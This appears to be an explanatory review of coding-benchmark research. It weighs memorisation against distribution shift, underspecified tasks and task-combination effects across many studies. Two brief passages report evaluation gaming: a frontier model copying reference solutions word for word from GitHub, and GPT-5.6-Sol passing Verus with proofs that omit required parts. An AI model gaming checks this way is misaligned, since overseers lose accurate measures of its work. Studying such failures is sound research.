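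Zhang and colleagues say the index measures behaviour and is not proof that a model trained on the original problem. To check the effect of wording, they had GPT-5 reword the original descriptions without changing the tasks. The average RAD across the Qwen-2.5-Instruct models was 0.00 on MBPP+ and 0.05 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.12 and 0.46 when the tasks themselves were rewritten. Wording alone therefore explains little of the loss. The researchers acknowledge that the loss could also come from distribution shift, or from a general difficulty in adapting to modified tasks.

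### Unfamiliar code

A model trained mostly on common code may do worse on rare code even if it has not memorised any particular solution. If a changed problem requires rarer code than the original, distribution shift and recall both predict the same drop in performance.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested how well models handle a rare but legal piece of Python. Python has a built-in function `len`, which gives the length of something, and another, `print`, which displays it. A programmer can swap their names:

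```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, the correct way to print the length of x is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` is now wrong.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from GitHub and added code before each one that swapped two built-in functions. They compared the probability a model assigned to the function's original code with the probability it assigned to the same code with the two names exchanged to match the swap. Every model in this test gave a higher probability to the original, incorrect code every time. In some families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, larger models favoured it more strongly.

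The chat models of the time didn't report such probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in under 4%, whereas guessing would have given 50%.

Recall could explain this, because the wrong option is the function's original code and the models may have trained on it. But a model that had never seen the function would probably prefer the same option, because `len` means length in almost all Python code. Larger models are generally better at predicting ordinary code, so they would also be more confident in the usual meaning. The test offers only the original code and a corrected version, so the only possible mistake is to choose the original, whether the model recalls the function or just expects `len` to have its usual meaning.

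Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, kept the task the same and changed only the code. They altered reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and the contest-problem set CodeContests without changing what the programs compute, for instance by renaming variables, swapping the order of two independent statements, or reversing the condition of an `if` statement and exchanging its branches. They then cut off the original and altered programs at the same point and had ten models complete both.

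The measured effect of an alteration is the average of |A′ − A|, where A is 1 if the completion of the original program passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and A′ is the same for the altered program. The effect reached 34% for one small model. Swapping independent statements usually had the least effect, while reversing conditions had effects of 16% to 33%. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, these figures include problems that a model solved only after the alteration as well as those it solved only before.

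One of Hooda and colleagues' examples resembles Codex's failure with the product. At each point in a triangle of numbers, a program must add the larger of the two numbers below. The original code checks whether the left number is larger than the right and, if so, adds the left one. The altered code checks whether the left number is smaller than or equal to the right, so the two branches must be swapped. StarCoder completed the altered program with the branches in their original order, so it adds the smaller number each time.

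Hooda and colleagues counted comparison operators in StarCoder's training data to see whether memorisation contributed to such errors. The operator `>` was 3.8 times as common as its opposite, `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered StarCoder's success by 16.9%, but the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5%. For the other two pairs of operators, success also fell more when the rarer operator replaced the more common one.

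They present this as a memorisation analysis, but it fits distribution shift at least as well. Operator frequency is a property of the training data as a whole, and a model may handle `<=` badly because it was trained on fewer examples of that operator, not because it remembers a particular program. They could have separated these explanations by comparing programs in the training data with programs outside it that use the same operators.

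### Known algorithms in unfamiliar forms

A model might also know a method well but be unable to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. Maveli and colleagues' benchmark, AlgoREval, tests this with 77 textbook algorithms, chosen because published code contains many copies of them. Each prompt names the algorithm, so the model doesn't have to work out which method to use. The 599 problems require these algorithms in seven programming languages, and some present the same graph (a network of points joined by lines) in up to four formats.

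Take three points, 0, 1 and 2, with lines from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. An edge list gives the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 2). An adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every point and a 1 wherever a line joins two points:

```
0 1 0
1 0 1
0 1 0
```

The models' success fell by more than ten percentage points when the graph format changed from an edge list to an adjacency matrix, even for the same algorithm. The two formats contain the same information, and converting one into the other takes a few lines of code.

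The 13 models with downloadable weights solved 41.2% of the problems on average, with scores from 12.9% to 88.0%. These models were fairly small, and their scores had little to do with their size or whether their developers had specialised them for code.

Many of the models' failures were not old answers to a different problem. In Python and JavaScript, the most common failure was a program that ran but gave a wrong result. In languages such as Rust and C++, which translate a whole program before running it, more programs failed during translation. On one graph problem, GPT-4o-mini found the right lines but didn't sort them. CodeLlama's Rust program for the same problem passed the graph to a function in a way Rust doesn't allow. In both cases the model seems to have used the right method but got a detail of the task or the language wrong.

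When Maveli and colleagues added pseudocode, an outline of the steps in no particular programming language, average success fell slightly, from 41.2% to 40.6%. On the 219 hardest problems, it rose only from 12.9% to 15.8%. Pseudocode should have helped a great deal if the models had lacked the algorithms altogether, so either it was poor or most of the difficulty lay in turning a method into correct code. Maveli and colleagues also warn that some models may never have seen a rare algorithm in Go or Rust. Without the training data, they can't tell whether a model never learned an algorithm or learned it and failed to recall it.

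Programming languages that hardly anyone uses provide a more extreme test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five esoteric ones, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub has at least 340 times as many projects labelled Python as projects labelled with any one of the five.

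The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run around a two-dimensional grid. Every model had the language's documentation in its prompt, and for this score GPT-5.4 also received up to five rounds of feedback from running its program.

According to the abstract of the first version of *EsoLang-Bench*, high scores on standard benchmarks increasingly reflect "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The revised paper instead attributes the gap to unfamiliar languages, and its analysis of GPT-5.4's errors supports that change. In the languages Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of the model's attempts failed before the program could start. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually had the right general algorithm but made mistakes writing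 it in the language, such as moving one memory cell too far.

Worked examples helped only when they gave a model something familiar to build on. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested four other rare languages and found that models could write some correct programs from documentation and a few examples, though far fewer than in common languages. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised success from 16.7% to 30.8% in one of these languages, Pyth, which is derived from Python. In the five languages they tested themselves, which are much less like Python, three examples raised success by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

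In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six models edit files and run programs while they worked on four of the five languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The weakest of the six solved 11.3%. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program that produced the code they needed. GPT-5.4's earlier low scores therefore reflected the difficulty of writing an unfamiliar language directly with little feedback, not an inability to solve the problems without a memorised answer.

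### Telling recall from unfamiliarity

The size of a performance drop can't show which explanation is right, because under both, a model should do worse when a problem changes, do worst when the new version calls for rare code, and do well on an exercise with many versions, like Fizz Buzz.

The explanations predict different wrong answers. If the model recalled its solution from the old problem, that solution should still pass the old problem's tests. There is no reason to expect this result over a crash, a missing sort or an arithmetic error if the model failed only because the changed problem was unfamiliar.

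Another of Zhang and colleagues' rewritten tasks asks for the nth dodecagonal number, 5n² − 4n, instead of the nth decagonal number, 4n² − 3n. For n = 3, the correct answer changes from 27 to 33. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved the original task but failed the new one. If its program returned 27, it was answering the old problem. If it returned 30, the model had probably misremembered or miscalculated the less common formula. Zhang and colleagues print both tasks and their reference solutions, but not the model's answer.

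Researchers could make this check on a large scale by running every failed program on the original problem's tests. Xia and colleagues released the models' answers to SUBTLE, and the original HumanEval tests are public. A high pass rate on the original tests would show that models often answer the original problem. None of these studies reports this pass rate.

Checking whether a model's program solves the old problem can miss some effects of recall. A model may recall the old solution but adapt it incorrectly, so that its program solves neither problem. The check can also produce false alarms, because a model that overlooks the changed word in a description will solve the old problem even if it has no stored solution. Habit can have the same effect, and may have done so when Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped the names of Python's functions.

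Output containing details that were missing from the prompt would help to rule out those alternatives. Karmakar and colleagues removed the input format from some prompts and changed the task in others. If they had made both changes in the same prompt, and Codex had printed the sum and read its input in the format HackerRank originally specified, a misreading of "product" could have explained the sum but not the format.

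## Are the new problems harder, or badly specified?

Memorisation is a good explanation for a model's failure on a changed or combined problem only if the new problem is about as hard as the old one and its description covers everything the tests check. The first condition is in doubt for COMBINE, because most models also did badly on single problems that GPT-4 had made harder. It is also in doubt for other benchmarks, several of which fail the second condition too.

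### Building on one's own solution

In *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out to make harder problems. For each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, they had the model DeepSeek-V2.5 write a second problem whose solution has to call the solution to the first. In one pair, the first function lists the prefixes of a word ("a", "ab", "abc"), and the second does this for every word in a list. The model being tested receives both problems in one prompt, with a note that the second solution calls the first, and writes both functions.

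OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, solved 76.2% of HumanEval Pro, compared with 96.2% or 97.6% of HumanEval (the paper gives both figures). Most of the models lost 10 to 15 percentage points. Yu and colleagues concluded that models which write single functions well still struggle to use their own code to solve more complex problems.

COMBINE-NAIVE simply chains two existing problems. Here, only the first problem is an existing one, and DeepSeek-V2.5 was told to make the second "more complex". Because of this difficulty mismatch, the drop doesn't separate the effect of combining two functions from the difficulty of the second. If o1-mini writes the first function correctly 97.6% of the time, it has to succeed on 78% of the second functions to score 76.2% overall. There is no measurement of how often it would write the second function correctly if given a working first one.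 If that rate were also 78%, having to write both functions would not have lowered its success rate on the second.

### What one example changes

Yu and colleagues also ran the test with an example in the prompt. The table shows some of their HumanEval Pro results. For the runs without an example, the last column counts the failures where Python stopped at an undefined name.

| Model | HumanEval | Pro, no example | Pro, one example | Undefined names |
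|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 76.2% | 84.8% | 8 of 39 failures |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 11 of 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 11 of 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base | 65.9% | 61.6% | 67.1% | 15 of 63 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instruction-tuned | 92.7% | 70.1% | 80.5% | 12 of 50 |
| OpenCoder-8B, base | 66.5% | 39.0% | 42.1% | 43 of 100 |
| OpenCoder-8B, instruction-tuned | 83.5% | 59.1% | 54.9% | 15 of 67 |

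With one example in the prompt, o1-mini solved 14 more problems, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to its HumanEval score. The published prompt template has a slot for the example after the two problems but doesn't include the example itself. One example is unlikely to have taught o1-mini much programming. It could have shown the model what form the answer should take, though it might also have shown how one function can build on another.

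The undefined-name errors suggest that some failures come from the form of the answer rather than the difficulty of the problem. In the pair about prefixes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named its second function `all_prefixes_of_strings`, while the tests call `all_prefixes_for_list`. The function is correct and would have passed all four published tests under the other name. Yu and colleagues say the prompt gave the right name, so the model was at fault, but for not following an instruction rather than for failing to combine the two functions. If all eight of o1-mini's undefined names were like this one, the right names would have raised its score from 76.2% to 81.1%.

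Some mismatches aren't clearly the model's fault. One of the second problems asks for the total and average volume of "a list of cones with their respective radii and heights". The tests supply each cone as a dictionary with the keys "radius" and "height". A DeepSeek model wrote a function that takes each cone as a pair of numbers, which fits the description equally well, and the program crashed. One sample call in the problem would have shown the required format.

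Answer format doesn't explain most of the failures. In 27 of o1-mini's 39 failures, the program ran but gave a wrong answer. Still, format can greatly lower a model's score, even on single problems. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73.2% of the original HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and attributes the low score to reasoning text in its answers that sometimes disrupted code extraction.

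### Before and after instruction tuning

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B differ in a way that looks like memorisation. The base version scored 65.9% on HumanEval and 61.6% on HumanEval Pro, a difference of about four points. Instruction tuning raised the HumanEval score by 27 points but the HumanEval Pro score by only 8.5, so the tuned version scored almost 23 points lower on HumanEval Pro than on HumanEval.

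Instruction tuning may have overfitted the model to HumanEval-style tasks. The tuning data may have contained many short Python exercises with docstrings, perhaps including copies of HumanEval, and practice on these would help less with a two-part problem. The results for the smallest Qwen model that Yu and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, fit this explanation best. Tuning raised its score from 43.9% to 70.7% on HumanEval but lowered it from 37.2% to 33.5% on HumanEval Pro.

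Differences in difficulty could produce the same numbers. The problems the base version solves are presumably easier, and their follow-ups may be easier too. After tuning, the model solved about 44 more problems on HumanEval. If these were harder and had harder follow-ups, the gain would be smaller on HumanEval Pro even without overfitting.

A third possibility is that the base version's HumanEval score is too low. Given one example, the base version solved 67.1% of HumanEval Pro, a slightly higher share than it solved of HumanEval. This is odd because a solution to the second problem depends on a solution to the first. Most likely, the base version can solve some HumanEval problems but doesn't answer them in the expected form when they appear alone. Yu and colleagues took HumanEval scores from earlier reports where they could, so the prompts may also have differed. If the base score is too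 low, the base version lost more between the two benchmarks than it seems, and part of what the model learned from tuning was how to present an answer.

OpenCoder-8B's results support this third reading. Tuning raised its score by 20 points on HumanEval Pro and 17 on HumanEval, although Yu and colleagues write that tuning helps less on HumanEval Pro. The tuned version had 33 fewer failures on HumanEval Pro, including 28 fewer from undefined names. No single explanation fits every pair of models, and none of the three requires the model to have recalled particular solutions.

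### Reference solutions that needed repair

DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote a solution and test inputs along with each new problem. When Yu and colleagues first ran the solutions on these inputs, only 64.0% of those for HumanEval Pro and 84.7% of those for MBPP Pro passed. The faults included wrong data types, positions beyond the end of a list and unhandled edge cases. The researchers corrected them by hand and sometimes reworded the problems. After three rounds, every solution passed.

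That final 100% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the expected outputs come from running the reference solutions. A solution that misinterprets its problem will agree perfectly with its own outputs. The researchers also checked the descriptions against the tests, but at least one mismatch survived. The description, as it appears in GPT-4o's answer, asks for the smallest number of elements to change in a grid so that every row and column reads the same in both directions. One test uses this grid:

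```
1 2 3 4
4 3 2 1
1 2 2 1
1 2 3 4
```

Changing every row to 1 2 2 1 takes six changes and makes every row and column a palindrome. The test requires the answer 8, which comes from counting the changes for rows (6) and columns (2) separately and adding them, so a program that finds the true minimum fails.

GPT-4o's program also adds the two counts, so it would pass this test. It failed another test, in which the rows of the "grid" have eight, seven and five numbers, so some columns are incomplete. One problem isn't enough to tell how common such faults are, but a model could fail this one while following the description exactly.

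### Requirements that the description leaves out

Benchmarks built from real projects have more of these faults, because their tests were written to check one particular change. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents with a human reviewer judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

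Some tests were too strict, some checked requirements that the prompt omitted, and others checked too little. Some prompts were also misleading. In one task, the prompt's example of a table-of-contents entry begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that exactly follows the prompt fails.

According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must be on broken tasks. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, but the agents' review named that as the main fault in only about 30 tasks. To pass the rest, a model had to produce something that the prompt didn't properly specify.

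Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how much such requirements affect scores. They used two language models to check, from each task's description and tests, whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. A task counted as overspecified only if both models flagged it. On tasks with known answers, this method identified 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

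One flagged task concerns a date-picking form in Django that crashes if someone enters a very large year. The bug report specifies only that the form should not crash, but the test requires it to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns whatever the user entered, as the form already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was over 50 points at every level of difficulty. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests only where they required something the task descriptions left open. When they reran 2,186 failed patches from those systems, 61% passed.

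Weaker tests will let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 32-point difference is good evidence that strict tests caused many of the failures. It doesn't prove that 61% of the patches were correct, because a loosened test may accept a wrong fix, and the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

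Repairing the descriptions leads to similar conclusions. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and discarded 89. For 141 of these 480, the main fault was a requirement that the description never stated. In one, two systems reported an application's name as "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test expected "Sample". Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. A model that fails so few can't be generally unable to combine the parts of a program, at least on tasks of this kind, although the score alone doesn't rule out that it recalled solutions.

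### How a missing name rewards memory

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a faulty task in SWE-bench Verified from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue report asks for a program's type hints to appear in diagrams of its structure, but the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue report doesn't mention.

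Suppose one model solves the problem correctly but puts the new code in an existing function, or in a helper with another name. The tests fail because `get_annotation` is missing, before they check any diagrams. Another model, trained on later versions of pylint, passes because it recalls the helper's name, even if it is no better at programming.

The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* makes the same complaint about tests that require exact class names, saying they test a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

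Tasks that require an unstated name can also create a gap between old and new problems. Suppose a model can write working code for 80% of tasks, and 30% of tasks require an unstated name. On an old benchmark, it has memorised half of those names, so it scores 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 0.5 × 80% = 68%. On a new benchmark with the same share of faulty tasks, it has memorised none of them and scores 56%. The 12-point drop comes from the memorised names, and the model is equally able to work out a new program on both benchmarks.

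Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model that supplies an unstated detail may have recalled it, guessed it, or inferred it from the project's other code. They suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the project, and comparing models released at different times. A name is probably inferred if a model can supply it only with the project's code, and more likely to be recalled if the model can supply it from the report alone and older models can't.

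Agents also leave out names that the benchmark did specify. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on features that change over several stages, examined cases where the hidden tests wouldn't compile with the agent's code. About three-quarters of the missing names had appeared in the task descriptions, 44.1% in the current stage's and 30.5% in an earlier stage's.

Supplying the details missing from a problem shows how many failures their absence caused. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) did this for descriptions of research ideas that lacked something a programmer would need. Adding the missing details raised the share of implementations that passed every test from 45% to 85%. The remaining 15% failed for some other reason.

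### Tasks that every model fails

If faulty descriptions cause many failures, they should be especially common among tasks that no model can solve. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 865 tasks from four benchmarks and examined the 114 that all six failed. Of these, 76 came from the hardest part of BigCodeBench, 35 from LiveCodeBench (a collection of recent contest problems), two from MBPP and one from HumanEval.

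The researchers found four kinds of failure, and some tasks had more than one. In 67 tasks, the models used a flawed or incomplete method. In 45, they treated the task as a different type of problem, and in 42 they got the output format wrong. In 29, they mishandled unusual inputs.

The second kind most resembles recall. The single HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a properly nested pair. "[[]]" does, but "[[]" doesn't, because its first bracket never closes. All six models treated this as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, in which a program keeps a list of open brackets and removes one whenever it finds a closing bracket. Their programs returned "true" as soon as they found one bracket inside another, without making sure the outer one closed. Sharifloo and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards familiar problems.

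That is a reasonable interpretation, and functional recall could produce such a bias. But these programs don't solve the balanced-bracket exercise either, since nothing in that exercise requires stopping at the first nested pair. The models seem to have adapted a familiar method to the new task and made a mistake. The researchers classified the failures by reading the programs and the tests they failed, but didn't compare the programs with training data.

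Many of the BigCodeBench failures had more to do with the tasks themselves. Some tasks asked for a table without naming its columns, but the tests required particular names. Familiar habits could also hurt a model. In a task that involves going through the addresses in a computer network, Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two that programmers conventionally reserve, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B went through all of them, as the prompt literally asked, and passed. Llama failed 101 of the 148 BigCodeBench tasks and Claude failed 109, although Claude did far better than Llama on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench.

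These 114 tasks are the ones no model solved, so they probably include a larger share of faulty tasks than the benchmarks as a whole. They can't show how often models' ordinary failures come from misapplying familiar methods.

### Making the comparison fair

Sharifloo and colleagues also checked whether models fail more often on tasks with complicated solutions. They measured each reference solution's length, branching, nesting and use of other functions. On LiveCodeBench, models failed more often when the reference solution was more complicated, though no single measure explained more than about a third of the variation. On the other three benchmarks, the link was weak and not statistically significant.

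This makes it hard to match problems for difficulty by looking at their solutions. Yu and colleagues used the number of lines in a solution as a rough measure of complexity, but models may solve one problem with a ten-line solution far more often than another. It would be better to match problems by success rates, measured on human programmers or on models that have trained on neither problem.

To measure how much combining two problems lowers a model's score in HumanEval Pro, researchers would need three scores from the same model: on the first problem alone, on the second with a correct first function supplied, and on both together. The product of the first two scores is the baseline for the third, assuming success on one problem is independent of success on the other. All three prompts should state the function names and input types, and either all or none should include a sample call.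 The researchers should also extract the programs in the same way and allow the same number of attempts.

The model must also have the same access to outside help on the old and new problems. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. An agent that can look up old solutions but not new ones will seem to have memorised the old ones.

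*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) accepts tasks that are hard because an early decision affects later steps, or because the programmer has to discover a project's unwritten conventions. It rejects tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in the project, or that have only one acceptable implementation and give no hint of it. Combined tasks are hard partly because early decisions affect later steps, so removing that difficulty would defeat the purpose of the test.

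Dan and colleagues checked for missing requirements by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, write a program from each repaired description alone. They kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. Both the old and the new problems in a comparison should pass this check. If a detail is missing, researchers should add it to both versions, because making requirements more explicit also changes the task, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes.

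## Does combining tasks cause failures of its own?

Dziri, Lu and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that language models become less accurate as they combine more steps. Accumulated errors alone would produce such a decline, so the test of whether combining tasks causes further failures is whether models fall below the independence baseline on combined tasks known to be solvable. CodeWalk, which Fang and colleagues released in October 2026, allows this comparison for several kinds of programming task.

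### How CodeWalk joins problems

CodeWalk starts with existing human-written problems. Each has a reference solution and a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Fang and colleagues treat the problems as points in a graph and draw a line between any two that can be combined. To build a task from N problems, CodeWalk picks one at random, then keeps adding problems connected to one it has already picked until it has N.

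In bug repair, a line joins two bugs if their official fixes change the same file. In the other three kinds of task (proving programs correct, judging how fast programs run, and deciding whether two programs do the same thing), a line joins two functions if one can take the other's output as its input.

CodeWalk keeps a combined task only if it passes two checks:

1. Every part is still unsolved in the combined program. Otherwise a task with three bugs might really have two.
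2. The combined reference solution passes the same verifier that will later grade the models.

CodeWalk built about 1,700 tasks this way without using a language model. Only 168 of 1,591 candidate groups of three bugs passed the checks.

One task involves two bugs in tabulate, a Python library that prints tables. The first occurs when a table's row labels have a name and the user hides the labels. The library still prints the name, which pushes the column headers out of place. The second occurs when the user asks the library to take the headers from the first row of an empty table. The library should print nothing, but it generates headers anyway. Both bugs are in the same function, and each official fix changes only a line or so.

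CodeWalk starts with the code as it was before either fix and adds the tests for both fixes. The model can run commands and edit the code until the tests pass. The prompt includes a list of the failing tests and a warning that there may be more than one bug, but not what the bugs are or how many there are.

### Several bugs in one program

Fang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, and two much stronger ones, Kimi-K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The table gives their success rates on bug repair and proof completion, with the independence baseline p^N in brackets.

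| Task and model | One part | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% (19%) | 6.5% (8%) |
| Repair, Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% (67%) | 43.5% (55%) |
| Repair, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% | 86.5% (100%) | 78.6% (100%) |
| Proof, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0.0% (1%) | 0.0% (0%) |
| Proof, Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% (77%) | 57.9% (68%) |
| Proof, GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% (88%) | 35.0% (83%) |

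Accumulated errors are enough to explain Qwen's results on bug repair, but not GPT-5.6-Sol's. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed all 200 single bugs, and even if its true success rate were only 98.5%, it should have solved about 96% of the three-bug tasks. Kimi-K3 also fell short of its baseline, but the gap could be due to chance.

If anything, the p^N baseline is too low. Bugs from the same file are probably similar in difficulty, so a model that can fix one is more likely than average to fix the next. Its success on combined tasks would then be above p^N if combining the bugs did no harm. Combining them may therefore have lowered Qwen's success somewhat, even though its results closely match p^N.

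Fang and colleagues also counted interference errors, which are failures on combined tasks whose parts the model had solved separately. These made up 8% of Qwen's failures on bug repair, 39% of Kimi-K3's and 100% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. The researchers concluded that models able to fix the bugs individually fail mainly because several bugs appear together, not because each bug is difficult.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the comparison with p^N, because they rise with a model's strength almost by definition. GPT-5.6-Sol never failed a single bug, so all its failures on combined tasks were necessarily interference errors. A model that seldom fixes single bugs can seldom make an interference error. Luck also produces some interference errors, because results vary from run to run. If a model's successes on single bugs were unrelated to which combined tasks it solved, the share of interference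 errors would be p^N. This expected share is 8% to 19% for Qwen, 55% to 67% for Kimi-K3 and 100% for GPT-5.6-Sol, so neither Qwen nor Kimi-K3 had more interference errors than luck could produce.

Fang and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-5.6-Sol fell below its baseline. First, the model has to find several faults from a single list of failing tests. In the tabulate task, both tests fail because of wrong headers, so a model might look for only one cause. Second, one fix can interfere with another. If a model rewrites the part of the function that handles headers to fix one bug, it may undo or block its fix for the other.

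The reference solution to every repair task is just the separate official fixes applied together, so collisions are avoidable and depend on how the model writes its edits. Fang and colleagues don't measure how many failures came from collisions and how many from difficulty finding the faults. They could separate the two causes by grouping the failing tests by bug, which would make the faults easier to find, or by combining bugs from different files, which would make collisions rarer.

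A third possibility is that the model ran out of turns, time or money. Each run ended after 100 turns, 25 minutes or $1.50 of computing, whether the task had one bug or three, and an unfinished run counted as a failure. Limits that are ample for one bug may be tight for three. Until someone repeats the test with limits that grow with the number of bugs, GPT-5.6-Sol's shortfall is good evidence that fixing three bugs in one task is harder than fixing them in three separate tasks, but not that the bugs interfere with one another.

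### One fix after another

Programmers usually fix bugs one at a time, each on top of earlier fixes. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this kind of work, using 100 chains of three to five real bugs from 54 Python projects. The bugs in a chain affect overlapping code. In one version of the test, the model starts each bug from code that contains the official fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, it starts from code that contains its own earlier fixes, whether or not they were correct.

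| Model | Official earlier fixes: bug 1, 2, 3 | Own earlier fixes: bug 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61%, 70%, 76% | 63%, 41%, 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60%, 68%, 72% | 60%, 38%, 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60%, 64%, 66% | 60%, 36%, 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44%, 49%, 53% | 45%, 25%, 15% |

With the official fixes in place, models did better on later bugs than on the first, so the later bugs aren't harder. The decline in the last column comes from the models' own earlier changes to the code. Letting a model keep its record of the earlier work made little difference. Across seven models and three ways of managing that record, the average success per bug was 36.5% without it and 36.9% with it.

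The share of whole chains that models completed fell only from 20.0% with the official fixes to 17.0% with the models' own. The 20.0% is roughly what accumulated errors predict, because models fixed 58.9% of single bugs with the official fixes, and 0.589³ is 20.4%. Every fix in a completed chain passed its tests, so models whose earlier fixes were all correct seem to do nearly as well on their own code as on the official code. Most of the extra failures must therefore come in chains where the model has already got a bug wrong. In those chains one failure causes others, which is a real interaction between tasks but is different from being unable to combine two things one can do.

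Jin and colleagues also looked at how earlier work causes later failures. Where they could trace a failure to a particular file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In a chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the official fix for one bug changed five files. The model changed only the two that the bug report named, and a test for a later bug then failed even though the model had edited the right file correctly. In a chain from amaranth, a hardware design tool, the model rewrote three files that the official fix had left unchanged. A later bug involved two of them, and all eight of its tests failed.

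Some of the "too little" cases may not be mistakes. A fix can cover everything in the bug report and still omit a reorganisation of the code that a later test depends on. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a small part of the failures may come from requirements that no model could infer from the reports.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) describes the same difficulty in successive upgrades of software packages, where agents met 44.8% of the requirements on average. That average alone doesn't show how much harder the chaining made the work.

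### Proofs that depend on one another

The largest shortfall in CodeWalk is in proof completion, where GPT-5.6-Sol solved 35% of the three-function tasks against a baseline of 83%. These tasks use Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Each function has a contract that states what must be true when the program calls the function and what the function then guarantees. CodeWalk removes the guarantees and proof steps from working code, and the model has to put them back.

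In one task, the first function takes the last letter of each word in a list, and the second checks whether any of those letters is a z. For "az" and "by", the letters are z and y, so the answer is true. The first function's contract has to guarantee that its output contains exactly the last letters of the words. A contract that guarantees only that the output has the right length would be true but too weak for Verus to confirm the result of the whole program, even if the model has proved the second function correct.

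GPT-5.6-Sol's errors are consistent with this explanation. In 70% of its failed proofs for three functions, Verus reported errors both in the code that joins the functions and elsewhere in the program. But Kimi-K3 solved 58% of the same tasks even though it scored lower than GPT-5.6-Sol on single functions, so stronger models don't generally have more of this difficulty.

The software that ran the test may be partly responsible for the failures. Fang and colleagues used AutoVerus, which gives a model up to ten rounds to correct its proof. GPT-5.6-Sol used all ten rounds on every proof it failed. Each correction was limited to 4,096 tokens, regardless of the number of functions. No model solved any task with ten functions, and GPT-5.6-Sol produced 19 programs that Verus accepted only because they left out required parts. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that the choice of software can make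 a large difference, with OpenAI's o4-mini succeeding on 20% of the benchmark's Rust proof tasks using AutoVerus and 41% using another system.

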